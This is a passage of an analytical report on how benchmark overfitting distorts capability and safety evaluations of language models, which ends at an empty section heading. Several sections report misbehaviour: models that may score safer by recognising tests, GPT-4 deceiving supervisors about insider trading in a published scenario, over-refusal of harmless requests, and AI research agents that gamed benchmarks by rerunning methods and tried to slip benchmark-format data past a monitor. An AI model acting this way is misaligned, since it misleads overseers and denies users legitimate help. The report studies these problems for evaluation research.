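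The selection correction is useful when a developer has only picked a checkpoint by its score. If A's developer had only chosen the best of five equally good, independent checkpoints on metric 1, the expected excess in A's score would be about 2.1 points. Subtracting that would leave A at about 78, so selection alone couldn't explain its 10-point lead over B.

Evaluators can also reduce the effect of differences in how much practice models have had with a format, with little extra computation. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small open model, follows a standard under which evaluators run a multiple-choice task both with lettered options and in the cloze format, and keep each model's better score, so that a model isn't marked down for never having learned to answer with a letter. To save computation, the developers ran MMLU only with letters. The comparison model, OLMo 2 1B, scored 26.9 after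 pretraining, barely above the 25 expected from guessing, so its score is weak evidence of what it knows.

The evaluator should publish fitted and untouched metrics in separate groups and avoid averaging across them. For the original scores in the example, she could report that C does best on the metrics its developer tuned for, and that the one untouched metric doesn't clearly separate the three models.

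### How developers compare their models

Published comparisons seldom rerun all the competing models under one setup. Of the 40 reports Türkoğlu examined, eight did so, 22 took some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports, and ten did neither. Eight of the 40 included a third-party evaluation, and only the report on Mistral 7B had both a full rerun and a third-party evaluation.

These counts are probably about right, but a person still needs to check them. Two AI models coded the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that every quotation they relied on appears in the report, but not that they interpreted it correctly. The sample also leaves out models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper, so practice in general may be worse.

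Scores copied from other reports are hard to compare even when no model was tuned on the benchmark. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, running the same benchmark with different evaluation software can change a score by more than 5 points, and randomness in a model's answers can change it by 1 to 3 points. A model can appear better than a competitor because its developer used more favourable settings.

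Rerunning every model under the same settings fixes this, and it also catches false or careless claims. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond with its own runs for eight models, one from each developer. The largest differences were for Llama 4 Maverick (69.8 published, 67.0 in Epoch's run) and Mistral Large (48.6 and 51.3). Mistral hadn't reported a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch's standard errors are between 2 and 3.2 points, so it could easily have missed a 3-point exaggeration in a single model. But the published scores were only 0.7 points higher on average, which gives no sign of widespread misreporting.

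A third-party rerun doesn't remove the effects of fitting, because the model gets the same questions and can give the same memorised answers. If Epoch had rerun Soofi S on GPQA before anyone found the paraphrased questions in the model's training data, it would probably have confirmed the inflated score. Third-party testing helps with fitting only if it uses questions or tasks that the developers haven't prepared for.

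### Development and unseen benchmarks

A developer can make later comparisons easier by holding some benchmarks back from the start. The Tülu 3 developers divided their tests into a development suite, which guided their choices of data and settings, and an unseen suite, whose scores they didn't look at until the models were finished. Each skill except safety had at least one benchmark in each suite. For mathematics, they used MATH during development and held back DeepMind Mathematics.

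With this division, the developers could see which improvements carried over. Between the first round of fine-tuning and the finished 70-billion-parameter model, the MATH score rose from 53.7 to 63.0, while the DeepMind score went from 49.7 to 49.8. The developers think formatting explains most of the difference. Their models had learned to write mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and kept doing so on DeepMind's questions, where it interfered with the reasoning and made the answers harder to extract automatically. A user who wanted plain answers would have had a similar problem, so the flat score is informative even if the model had become better at mathematics.

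An even clearer case is the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, which tests 25 kinds of constraint on an answer. The developers wrote a new benchmark, IFEval-OOD, with 52 different ones. They also trained a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that left out only the synthetic prompts generated from descriptions of imaginary people. The model scored 72.8 on IFEval with these prompts and 53.6 without them. On IFEval-OOD, it scored 17.6 with them and 18.0 without. The prompts improved the score on the development benchmark but apparently didn't help with other kinds of constraint.

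The division also changes the comparison with Meta's own chat versions of Llama 3.1, which started from the same base models. The table shows averages calculated from the individual scores, without the safety tests. (The developers print 36.4 for the smaller Llama's unseen average, but its seven scores average 37.4.)

| Model | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 63.2 | 34.2 |
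| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 75.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.9 | 51.3 |

At both sizes, Tülu scores higher than Llama on the benchmarks Tülu's developers used but lower on the ones they held back. The held-back benchmarks are harder for all the models, so the lower scores in the second column don't matter here.

But the label "unseen" applies only to Tülu, whose developers warn that they don't know whether Meta used five of the seven unseen benchmarks to develop Llama. The other two, HREF and IFEval-OOD, were new. HREF compares answers to general instructions, and the judge for most of its tasks was Llama 3.1 70B Instruct itself, which may score answers like its own higher. IFEval-OOD is therefore the cleanest comparison. Llama leads on it by 1.8 points at the smaller size and 6.7 at the larger, so at least some of Tülu's advantage on the development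 suite seems to have come from tuning.

Developers of later open models have kept the practice. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports a held-out suite that played no part in development decisions. For Olmo 3, the institute's developers held back four of the suite's 43 benchmarks, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) also reports held-out tests that were run only after release. *OPEN-1B* follows OLMo 2 in listing development and held-out benchmarks in separate columns.

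Readers still have to check the labels. OLMo 2's layout lists GSM8K as held out, but it is a fitted metric for that model because the institute's developers used the GSM8K test score to judge one of its mathematics datasets.

A single held-out benchmark per skill can also mislead. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 70B score almost the same on Olmo's development benchmarks for mathematics (61.9 and 62.0), but Llama leads by 10.7 points on the held-out DeepMind questions. In programming, Olmo's lead grows from 3.4 points on the development benchmarks to 10.0 on the held-out one. If overfitting were the only reason the gaps changed, Olmo should have lost ground in both skills. The benchmarks evidently differ in content too, and separating that effect from overfitting would take several held-out benchmarks per skill.

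### Do hidden tests help?

Benchmark makers can also keep the questions secret from everyone. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, advise against relying on this alone. They studied 60 language benchmarks to find out why some stop distinguishing between the best models, which they call saturation. For each benchmark they took the scores of the five best models and calculated

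*R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/SE and *S* = exp(−*R*²),

where *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the first and fifth scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions as the effective sample size. The index *S* is 1 when the top five are tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and private benchmarks had about the same distribution as public ones.

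This is weak evidence against secrecy, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. With a group that small, even a large difference could go undetected.

The index also doesn't measure fitting. A secret benchmark will still saturate if the best models have all mastered its task, and this isn't a flaw in the test. Fitting can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five equally good models all score 70% on 500 questions, so that *S* is 1. If one developer trains on leaked answers and its model scores 90%, *R* rises to 1.73 and *S* falls to 0.05. By this measure the benchmark distinguishes very well between the top models, although their scores differ only because of the leak.

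Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise for a familiar format even when they can't see the questions. This is plausible and fits the evidence that practice with multiple choice raises scores on new multiple-choice questions, but their data aren't enough to distinguish this effect from ordinary progress. They do show that the best models' scores tend to remain distinguishable for longer on larger test sets, so a hidden test of 200 questions may be less useful than one of 2,000.

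A direct way to test whether hiding questions makes a difference would be to compare scores on public and hidden questions drawn at random from the same pool. If memorised answers inflate the public scores, models whose developers trained on the public questions should show the largest drop on the hidden ones. Like a test on a held-out half of the benchmark, this comparison would not detect gains from practice with the format, which can raise both scores.

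### When a buyer should prefer the fitted model

All these remedies assume that an advantage from tuning should be removed, but a buyer may reasonably want it counted. Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort letters into twelve categories, and metric 2 tests models on a random sample of such letters. C scores 74 on it and B scores 62. If C's developer trained on other letters of the same kind, the insurer can expect C to sort about 74% of letters correctly and B about 62%. The reason C is better doesn't matter to the insurer, so an evaluator who dropped metric 2 for fairness would remove the score the insurer needs most.

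The argument is sound, but it depends on how C was fitted. If its developer trained on the test letters themselves, C may do much worse on new letters. Testing the models on a sample of the insurer's own recent letters would settle this. A sample of 500 would be enough to confirm a 12-point gap, because the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points.

The work also has to stay the same. Tülu 3's synthetic prompts would greatly help a customer who needs exactly the constraints in IFEval, but apparently wouldn't help one who needs others. If the insurer expects to change her categories every year, a metric that nobody tuned for may predict C's performance better than metric 2.

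Finally, she might be able to train B herself. If common fine-tuning on a few thousand letters raises B's score to 75, choosing C would mean paying its developer for training she could do cheaply. The untouched metric, metric 3, is fair to all three models but may be no use to her. If it tests chess problems, for example, the scores are irrelevant to the insurer.

### Can data used to build a model also support it?

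Philosophers of science have a similar disagreement about theories. Many scientists think a theory gets more support from predicting an observation than from being adjusted to fit it afterwards. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober compare a scientist who fits her theory to all the data with another who fits hers to some of the data and then correctly predicts the rest. They argue that the first scientist's approach is worse only if her method doesn't guard against overfitting. When we don't know how the two worked, the successful prediction is evidence that the second scientist didn't overfit. If we already know that both were careful, it matters much less whether the data were predicted or fitted.

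In the regression of house prices, the optimism is known, so the researcher can add it to the error on the old prices to estimate the error on new ones without collecting any. For the model with 10 parameters, the estimate was 1.1. A model with 40 parameters would fit the old prices better, with an expected error of 0.6, but its optimism is 0.8, so its estimate is 1.4. The researcher can therefore use the same data to fit both models and to tell which is better.

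Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl go further in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), arguing that it is entirely proper to use the same data both to tune a model and to confirm it. Climate scientists adjust their models to match past records, and many hold that those records can't then count in the models' favour. Steele and Werndl take a Bayesian view, in which evidence supports whichever hypothesis made it more probable. On this view, finding that some parameter settings fit the records better than others is itself a form of confirmation.

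Suppose a coin gives 8 heads in 10 tosses. A coin with a bias of 0.8, the value that fits best, makes this exact sequence 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin does. That comparison unfairly favours the biased coin, because its bias was chosen after the tosses. A Bayesian who started with no idea of the bias would average over every value from 0 to 1, which lowers the ratio to 2.1. The tosses still favour a biased coin, but the averaging penalises that hypothesis for its flexibility. In a later paper, *Model-Selection Theory* (2018), Steele and Werndl add that the right treatment of such data depends on the statistical framework, and that a simple ban on using the same data to fit and test a model is too crude.

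On either view, a fitted benchmark score can count as evidence if the evaluator can calculate how much the fitting raised it. She can do that for a coin or a linear regression, but for a language model she would need to know what was in the training data, how strongly it affected the answers and how many versions the developer tried. Most developers publish none of this. Leaving fitted metrics out of the main comparison is therefore a sensible default, unless the developer has disclosed enough. If A's developer can document that it never trained for metric 1 and only chose among five checkpoints, the evaluator can deduct about two points and include the score.

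## What does safety fine-tuning do to safety benchmark scores?

A company can't easily check whether a chatbot is safe by testing it on the company's own data, as the insurer in the last example could check a fitted model on a few hundred of its own letters. Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, and the people who send them change their wording when it stops working. Companies therefore rely heavily on published safety benchmarks, and developers train their models for the behaviour these benchmarks measure.

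Most safety benchmarks are lists of harmful requests. An evaluator sends each one to the model, and a second model, the judge, classifies the answer as a refusal or not. The score is usually the share of requests refused. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 requests in 44 categories, and its judge is a small language model fine-tuned on 2,640 human-labelled answers. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), some researchers now also count an answer as safe if it explains the dangers without giving usable help.

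In safety fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with good responses, or rewards such responses during reinforcement learning. This is almost by definition training on the task that safety benchmarks test, even if the developer never looks at the benchmarks. People generally don't object to this as long as the model also refuses harmful requests the developer didn't foresee.

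### Three ways to a higher score

Suppose safety fine-tuning raises a model's refusal rate on a public benchmark from 70% to 90%. The model may have become safer in general. It may instead have learned to refuse the wording of well-known prompts, which circulate widely and are easy to train on. Or it may have learned to recognise when someone is testing it, and to behave better then. These invented refusal rates show how the explanations differ:

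| What the model learned | Known prompts | Same requests, reworded | Same requests in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer behaviour in general | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| To refuse known wording | 90 | 72 | 72 |
| To recognise a test | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Rewording the test reveals the second explanation but not the third, because a reworded test can still look like a test. The last column would distinguish between the explanations, but an evaluator can rarely fill it in. More than one explanation can also be true, each accounting for part of the gain.

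A model can also learn to refuse harmless requests because they contain risky-sounding words. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes Llama 2 refusing to explain how to kill a Python process, a routine way to stop a program, on the grounds that it could not advise on harming any living being. Most benchmarks of such mistakes test each prompt on its own, as *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out, so they can't show whether a small change in wording would reverse the answer.

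Similar doubts apply to safety classifiers, which are separate models that block harmful requests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 points. The new prompts may also have been harder.

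### New requests and a misleading average

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested 24 models on new harmful requests written by a program. The program draws on a database of real AI incidents to write the requests, checks that each one is valid, and keeps those that best distinguish between models. The paper compares the resulting ranking with that from aiXamine, a fixed set of safety tests that Deniz had helped to build.

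The two rankings were unrelated, with Kendall's *τ* of −0.016, mostly because aiXamine's safety score averages two kinds of tests. Seven of its nine tests measure whether the model refuses harmful requests, and the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues used only the seven refusal tests, *τ* rose to 0.670, with a 95% interval of 0.478 to 0.841. The low correlation for the full score is therefore not strong evidence that developers had fitted their models to the old prompts.

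They argue that other safety leaderboards have the same problem, but their evidence is weaker. On the ten models shared with HELM Safety, an independent suite, HELM's overall average agreed with the new ranking slightly better (0.600) than its refusal tests alone did (0.511). aiXamine had a *τ* of 0.467 on those ten models, so its near-zero figure may depend partly on which models are compared.

The drop in scores is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 had all scored at least 93% on aiXamine, and all fell to 70% or less on the new requests. Training on the old prompts could explain some of the drop, but the program selected requests that some models fail, which would lower scores even without such training. Changes in the models' ranking are better evidence of such training than changes in their scores, and the ranking on the refusal tests mostly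 stayed the same.

### Training on documents about tests

Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied the third explanation in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* by teaching models what evaluations look like without showing them any test questions. They generated about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents describing seven traits of evaluations, including checkable answers, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, unfilled placeholders and unusually broad access to systems. A model might pick up similar knowledge in ordinary pretraining if the data includes many papers and posts about AI benchmarks.

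They trained three models to predict the next token of these documents. They also trained control versions of Qwen3 and GLM on random web pages. For Nemotron, the published comparison is with a version trained on a different set of synthetic documents from earlier research. Each table cell gives the percentage of requests refused by the original model, the version trained on documents about evaluations, and the control, in that order.

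| Test | Nemotron 49B | Qwen3 32B | GLM 4.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 9.7 / 30.7 / 16.5 | 8.0 / 22.7 / 5.1 | 50.0 / 43.4 / 44.9 |
| StrongREJECT | 38.3 / 55.9 / 18.6 | 24.0 / 33.9 / 10.5 | 95.5 / 85.8 / 95.2 |
| Triggers, hypothetical | 47.0 / 55.5 / 49.5 | 31.0 / 46.0 / 17.5 | 63.0 / 63.0 / 62.5 |
| Triggers, realistic | 68.0 / 68.5 / 61.5 | 45.0 / 60.0 / 32.0 | 71.5 / 76.5 / 69.0 |
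| OR-Bench, harmful | 72.0 / 80.0 / 71.0 | 78.0 / 78.0 / 61.0 | 84.0 / 88.0 / 86.0 |
| OR-Bench, harmless | 4.5 / 12.2 / 6.5 | 8.8 / 8.2 / 7.0 | 26.1 / 23.0 / 43.5 |

Across the five sets of harmful requests, the documents raised refusals by an average of 11 points for both Nemotron and Qwen3. The control, random web pages, lowered Qwen3's refusals by 12 points, so the documents' effect on Qwen3 looks even larger by comparison. GLM's refusals fell slightly on average, so the paper's claim that such knowledge makes models score safer rests mainly on the Nemotron and Qwen3 results.

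Another benchmark, Agentic Misalignment, measures how often a model acting on its own in a fictional workplace does something harmful. Nemotron's rate fell from 39.7% to 2.8%, compared with 27.3% for its control. Qwen3's fell from 37.0% to 8.8%, compared with 41.7% for its control. GLM's fell from 18.7% to 8.3%, but training on random web pages lowered it to 8.0%, so the documents' subject can't explain that drop.

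Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test. The researchers used another model to find such remarks and analyzed the responses without them separately. In these responses, Nemotron still refused more on five of the six measures, by an average of 8.9 points, and Qwen3 on four, by an average of 9.1. An auditor who checks a model's reasoning for such remarks would therefore miss most of this effect. Searching the training data for test questions would miss it too.

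The experiment doesn't establish that the models recognised the tests. Some of the documents were about harmful requests and ethical dilemmas, and these may have made the models more careful in general. A control made of documents about the same subjects, with no mention of testing, would help separate the two explanations. So would measurements in settings that look like ordinary use, because a model that has become more careful in general should improve there as well. Without these, it is unclear whether the higher scores are misleading.

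### A published scenario that may make models look worse

Exposure to a safety test might also lower the score. In 2024, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published a scenario in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader under pressure, was willing to trade on inside information and deceive its supervisors about it. In a later experiment, described in a forum article, other researchers wrote 200 versions of the scenario with the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, fifty slightly shorter, fifty slightly longer and fifty much longer. They ran the original and each new version 100 times on every model.

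Claude Sonnet 4 never took part in the insider trading. Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but in only 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in 0% of runs with much shorter versions and about 30% with slightly shorter ones. The researchers suggest that the published prompt had entered the training data and created a blind spot around itself. This is conceivable, since the published material includes examples of an AI misbehaving in exactly this situation, and language models learn to continue text the way similar text continues in their training data.

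The evidence is thin, however. Versions about as long as the original also produced more misbehaviour in both newer models, so the cause may be length or detail, since a very short version has less room to describe the pressure on the trader. The older Llama 2 also misbehaved more as the prompt approached the original's length, and its results on the published wording weren't unusual. The experiment used a single scenario, and the researchers couldn't check whether any model had been trained on it. Scheurer and colleagues had included a marker string to help developers keep the scenario out of training data. Testing the explanation directly would require training one copy of a model on the published scenario and another on unrelated text.

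If exposure does have this effect, a low safety score is no more trustworthy than a high one. Rewording the prompt would also make a contaminated model look better, whereas on a capability benchmark it would make the model look worse.

### Refusing harmless requests

The most obvious metric that safety training affects indirectly is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model refuses. A harmless question about killing a process shares words and form with a harmful one about killing a person, so on the gradient account, training on one should change how the model responds to the other. A model that refused everything would also get a perfect score on a benchmark of harmful requests.

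Deniz and colleagues measured both kinds of behaviour on newly written requests. They counted a harmful request as handled safely if the model refused it or gave a harmless answer. The table shows results for six of their models.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.1 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 7.2 |
| Claude 4.5 | 93.2 | 3.2 |
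| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 55.5 | 0.0 |

For the 14 models in their main tables, the rank correlation between the share of harmful requests handled safely and the share of harmless requests refused is about 0.78, so models that are safer by this measure usually refuse more harmless requests too. The pattern also appears within the Gemma 3 family, where the version with 1 billion parameters handled 93.8% of harmful requests safely and refused 3.7% of harmless ones, while the version with 27 billion scored 85.5% and 0.3%. But Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o refuse about the same share of harmless requests, even though Claude 4.5's share of harmful requests handled safely is 25 percentage points higher.

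Al Hasan and Biswas reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an audit of 21 open-weight models. If refusing more requests made models safer, models that refuse more harmless requests should comply with fewer harmful ones, so the two rates should have a strong negative correlation. They found a correlation of −0.032 and concluded that the two failures are effectively independent. Qwen2.5 7B did well on both, refusing 0.8% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and complying with 0.16% of the harmful ones. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.26% of harmless requests but complied with 29.7% of harmful ones.

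Much of this disagreement may be due to one model. Airavata, built for Hindi, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. In the OR-Bench scores that Al Hasan and Biswas publish, leaving out Airavata changes the correlation from about zero to about −0.38. That correlation no longer suggests independence, but it is modest and, with so few models, not statistically significant.

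Measurement error in harmful compliance also pushes their correlation towards zero. The two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B, agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates (*r* = 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356). Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.11% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark according to the first judge and 1.12% according to the second. The judges disagreed most about answers that gave partial help or began with a warning.

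Both studies compare finished models, which differ in many ways besides their safety training, so comparing the same model before and after that training is more informative. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested became markedly more likely to refuse harmless requests after safety training. Models trained with R2D, an existing method, refused a high share of harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method did better, though it also caused some unnecessary refusals.

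That paper combines the two rates into an F1 score, which treats a refused harmful request as a success. With *P* as the share of refusals that were justified and *R* as the share of harmful requests refused,

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests can be combined into an F1 score, which penalises blanket refusal but depends on the mix of requests. Suppose an evaluator uses 300 harmful and 500 harmless requests. A model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones scores 0.83, while one that refuses 85% and 2% scores 0.90. With 1,500 harmless requests, the first model's score falls to 0.64, though its behaviour hasn't changed. Publishing the two refusal rates side by side is clearer.

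### Answers that the judge can't interpret

Fine-tuning for an unrelated task can also change safety scores. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on five harmless datasets, including school science, mathematics and yes-or-no questions. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers.

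After fine-tuning on ARC's multiple-choice questions, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the most accurate version of Qwen3 4B, and from 6.8% to 35.8% for Qwen3 8B. But when the researchers read the output of a Qwen3 4B model trained this way, they found that many answers were a single letter, because the model had learned to treat every question as multiple choice. These answers were harmless, yet Llama Guard, the model used as the judge, labelled many of them unsafe, probably because it had never been trained on anything like them. The researchers conclude that the higher scores for harmfulness reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

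A judge that checks only whether the model did what the user wanted would probably make the opposite mistake and count the same letter as a refusal. To detect the problem, the researchers recommend that safety evaluations also measure the perplexity of the answers, since incoherent text usually has high perplexity. A person reading a few dozen answers would also notice it.

Judges and benchmarks gave conflicting results even when the answers were coherent. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was well below its original harmfulness on SORRY-Bench but above it on requests drawn from BeaverTails, another safety benchmark. A researcher who used only one of these benchmarks could report that mathematics training makes the model safer or more dangerous, depending on which one they chose. As the smallest model was fine-tuned on general instructions, the share of its answers judged harmful fell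 while the share of requests it complied with rose.

The same study tested SafeLoRA, a method intended to preserve safety during fine-tuning. SafeLoRA subtracts a base model's parameters from those of its safety-trained version and treats the difference as the directions that matter for safety. It then adjusts later updates that point too far away from those directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K gave Llama 3.1 8B an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmful rate of 6.9%. The safest SafeLoRA version lowered the harmful rate to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%. Another version kept nearly all the accuracy (67.8%) with a harmful rate of 3.2%. For Qwen3 8B trained on science questions, SafeLoRA made both accuracy and safety worse.

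The researchers chose the safest version by its harmful rate on the same 1,840 requests. If 20 versions all had a true rate of 3%, selection alone would make the best one look about 0.7 percentage points safer than it is, which is as large as the difference between the two SafeLoRA versions.

### The same training with a different seed

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much a safety score varies by chance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two general instruction datasets from which safety questions had been removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. These runs and a further experiment on Llama produced 150 checkpoints, which they scored on SORRY-Bench.

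In the most extreme case, the same Llama model, trained on the same data with the same settings, complied with 73% or 82% of the harmful requests depending on the random seed. A nine-point difference between a model trained with a new safety method and one trained without it could therefore be due to chance. Results also varied when the benchmark was rerun on a single fine-tuned model, because its output is partly random, and they generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

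Every model complied substantially more often after fine-tuning, whichever dataset and seed the researchers used, but the size of the increase varied considerably. To test whether the content of the data caused the increase, they also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance then rose much less, and after one pass on one dataset it fell. The new content therefore seems to matter more than the fine-tuning process itself.

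These were small models, and larger ones may vary less. Still, Nemotron's 8-point gain on OR-Bench's harmful requests would be hard to interpret on its own if it came from a single run. The 37-point drop on Agentic Misalignment is much less likely to be noise.

### Optimising against ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents deliberately tune models on safety benchmarks. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again.

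The agents optimised three to five benchmark scores for each failure. For each benchmark, an evaluation program calculated the fraction of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.57 but the geometric mean is only 0.4.

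The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and a monitoring model rejected any method that used benchmark data. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The table gives six of the ten.

| Failure | Benchmarks optimised | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | MASK (three parts) | DeceptionBench |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
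| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other games from MACHIAVELLI |
| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | Another part of PrivaCI-Bench |

The top-scoring method beat the original model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The evidence is weaker for power seeking and privacy, because the held-out questions came from a benchmark that the agents were also optimising, as in the MuSR experiments. The other checks are more demanding. StrongREJECT, for example, uses a type of jailbreak absent from the optimised benchmarks. When agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to held-out benchmarks, so the variety of optimised benchmarks seems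 to have been important.

As a final check, the researchers used Petri, a program in which one model invents situations and talks to the model under test for up to five turns, and a judge then rates the worst behaviour. They had used the held-out benchmark as a validation set, to choose which methods to test this way, but they did not use Petri to choose anything in these runs. The selected methods improved behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both held the conversations and judged them, but the monitor had barred training data written by Claude, so the judge had little chance to favour its own style.

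The optimised scores themselves are less reliable. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the human researchers could only submit an idea, not test and improve it, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 independent methods each had a true accuracy of 50% on a single 200-question benchmark, the best would score about 9 points too high by chance. Combining several benchmarks reduces this excess, and the held-out results show that much of the improvement was real.

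Some agents tried to exploit such luck by running the same method again in the hope of a better score. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were such reruns. One rerun reached the top three for its failure. In ten attempts, an agent tried to make training data in the format of a benchmark without alerting the monitor. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating.

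### What the fixes cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on samples of 200 to 300 questions each from MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. Samples this small could reveal only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though some of the runs share a starting model and aren't fully independent. The methods therefore probably reduced instruction following indirectly, and Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities is too strong.

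The check in these runs also didn't include over-refusal. In later runs on larger models, the researchers rejected methods that made a model refuse more harmless requests or show more awareness of being tested. Checking for test awareness is a sensible precaution against the third way to a higher score, but if the check relies on what the model writes, it could miss the silent effect that Deckenbach and colleagues found.

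In one of those later experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check. The closeness of the two scores therefore doesn't show that the models are about equally safe in use.

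After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that is set up incorrectly and can't be solved within the permitted limits. Such tests can show whether the failure comes back. If Anthropic also trains its models on similar exercises, it will need different ones to find out whether the improvement extends to situations nobody has thought of.

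## What does a safety certificate show if developers can train for its test?

A certification benchmark is a test whose result decides a grade, label, licence or market access. It usually has a pass mark, so developers only have to reach that mark, whereas in a ranking every extra point helps them. They usually know which kinds of harmful request the test covers, since companies need to know what a standard requires. They may also be able to try again if their model fails.

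### How a certified model can exceed the limit

Suppose a certificate allows a chatbot to give a harmful answer, or *violation*, to at most 1% of harmful requests. A developer tunes her model on the kinds of request that the standard names. It then violates on 0.5% of those requests and on 5% of harmful requests of other kinds. (All these numbers are invented.) The certifier tests it on hidden prompts that she has never seen. They are all of the tested kinds, so the model passes easily. In use, 40% of the harmful requests are of other kinds, and the violation rate is

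0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.3%.

The developer hasn't cheated, and 0.5% is an accurate estimate of the model's violation rate on the kinds of prompts tested. Hiding the prompts prevents a model from memorising answers to them, but the developer can still fit her model to the specification that the prompt writers worked from. Comparing the model's results on the public practice prompts and the hidden ones wouldn't reveal this, because the violation rate is 0.5% on both.

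A safer model can also fail the test while a less safe one passes. Suppose a competitor's untuned model violates on 1.2% of harmful requests of every kind. It fails, although in use it violates about half as often as the certified, tuned model. If *p* is the share of harmful requests that are of kinds the test doesn't cover, the tuned model violates on 0.5 + 4.5*p* percent of all harmful requests, so the untuned model is safer whenever *p* is above about 16%. The test doesn't measure *p* or the violation rate on the kinds it doesn't cover.

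A certifier could keep some of the tested hazards secret so that the test includes requests the developer hadn't prepared for. But a company that failed could fairly complain that it hadn't known what the test covered. As a compromise, the certifier could publish the hazards and vary the form of the requests, for example by adding languages, long conversations or new ways of disguising them.

### Retrying after a failure

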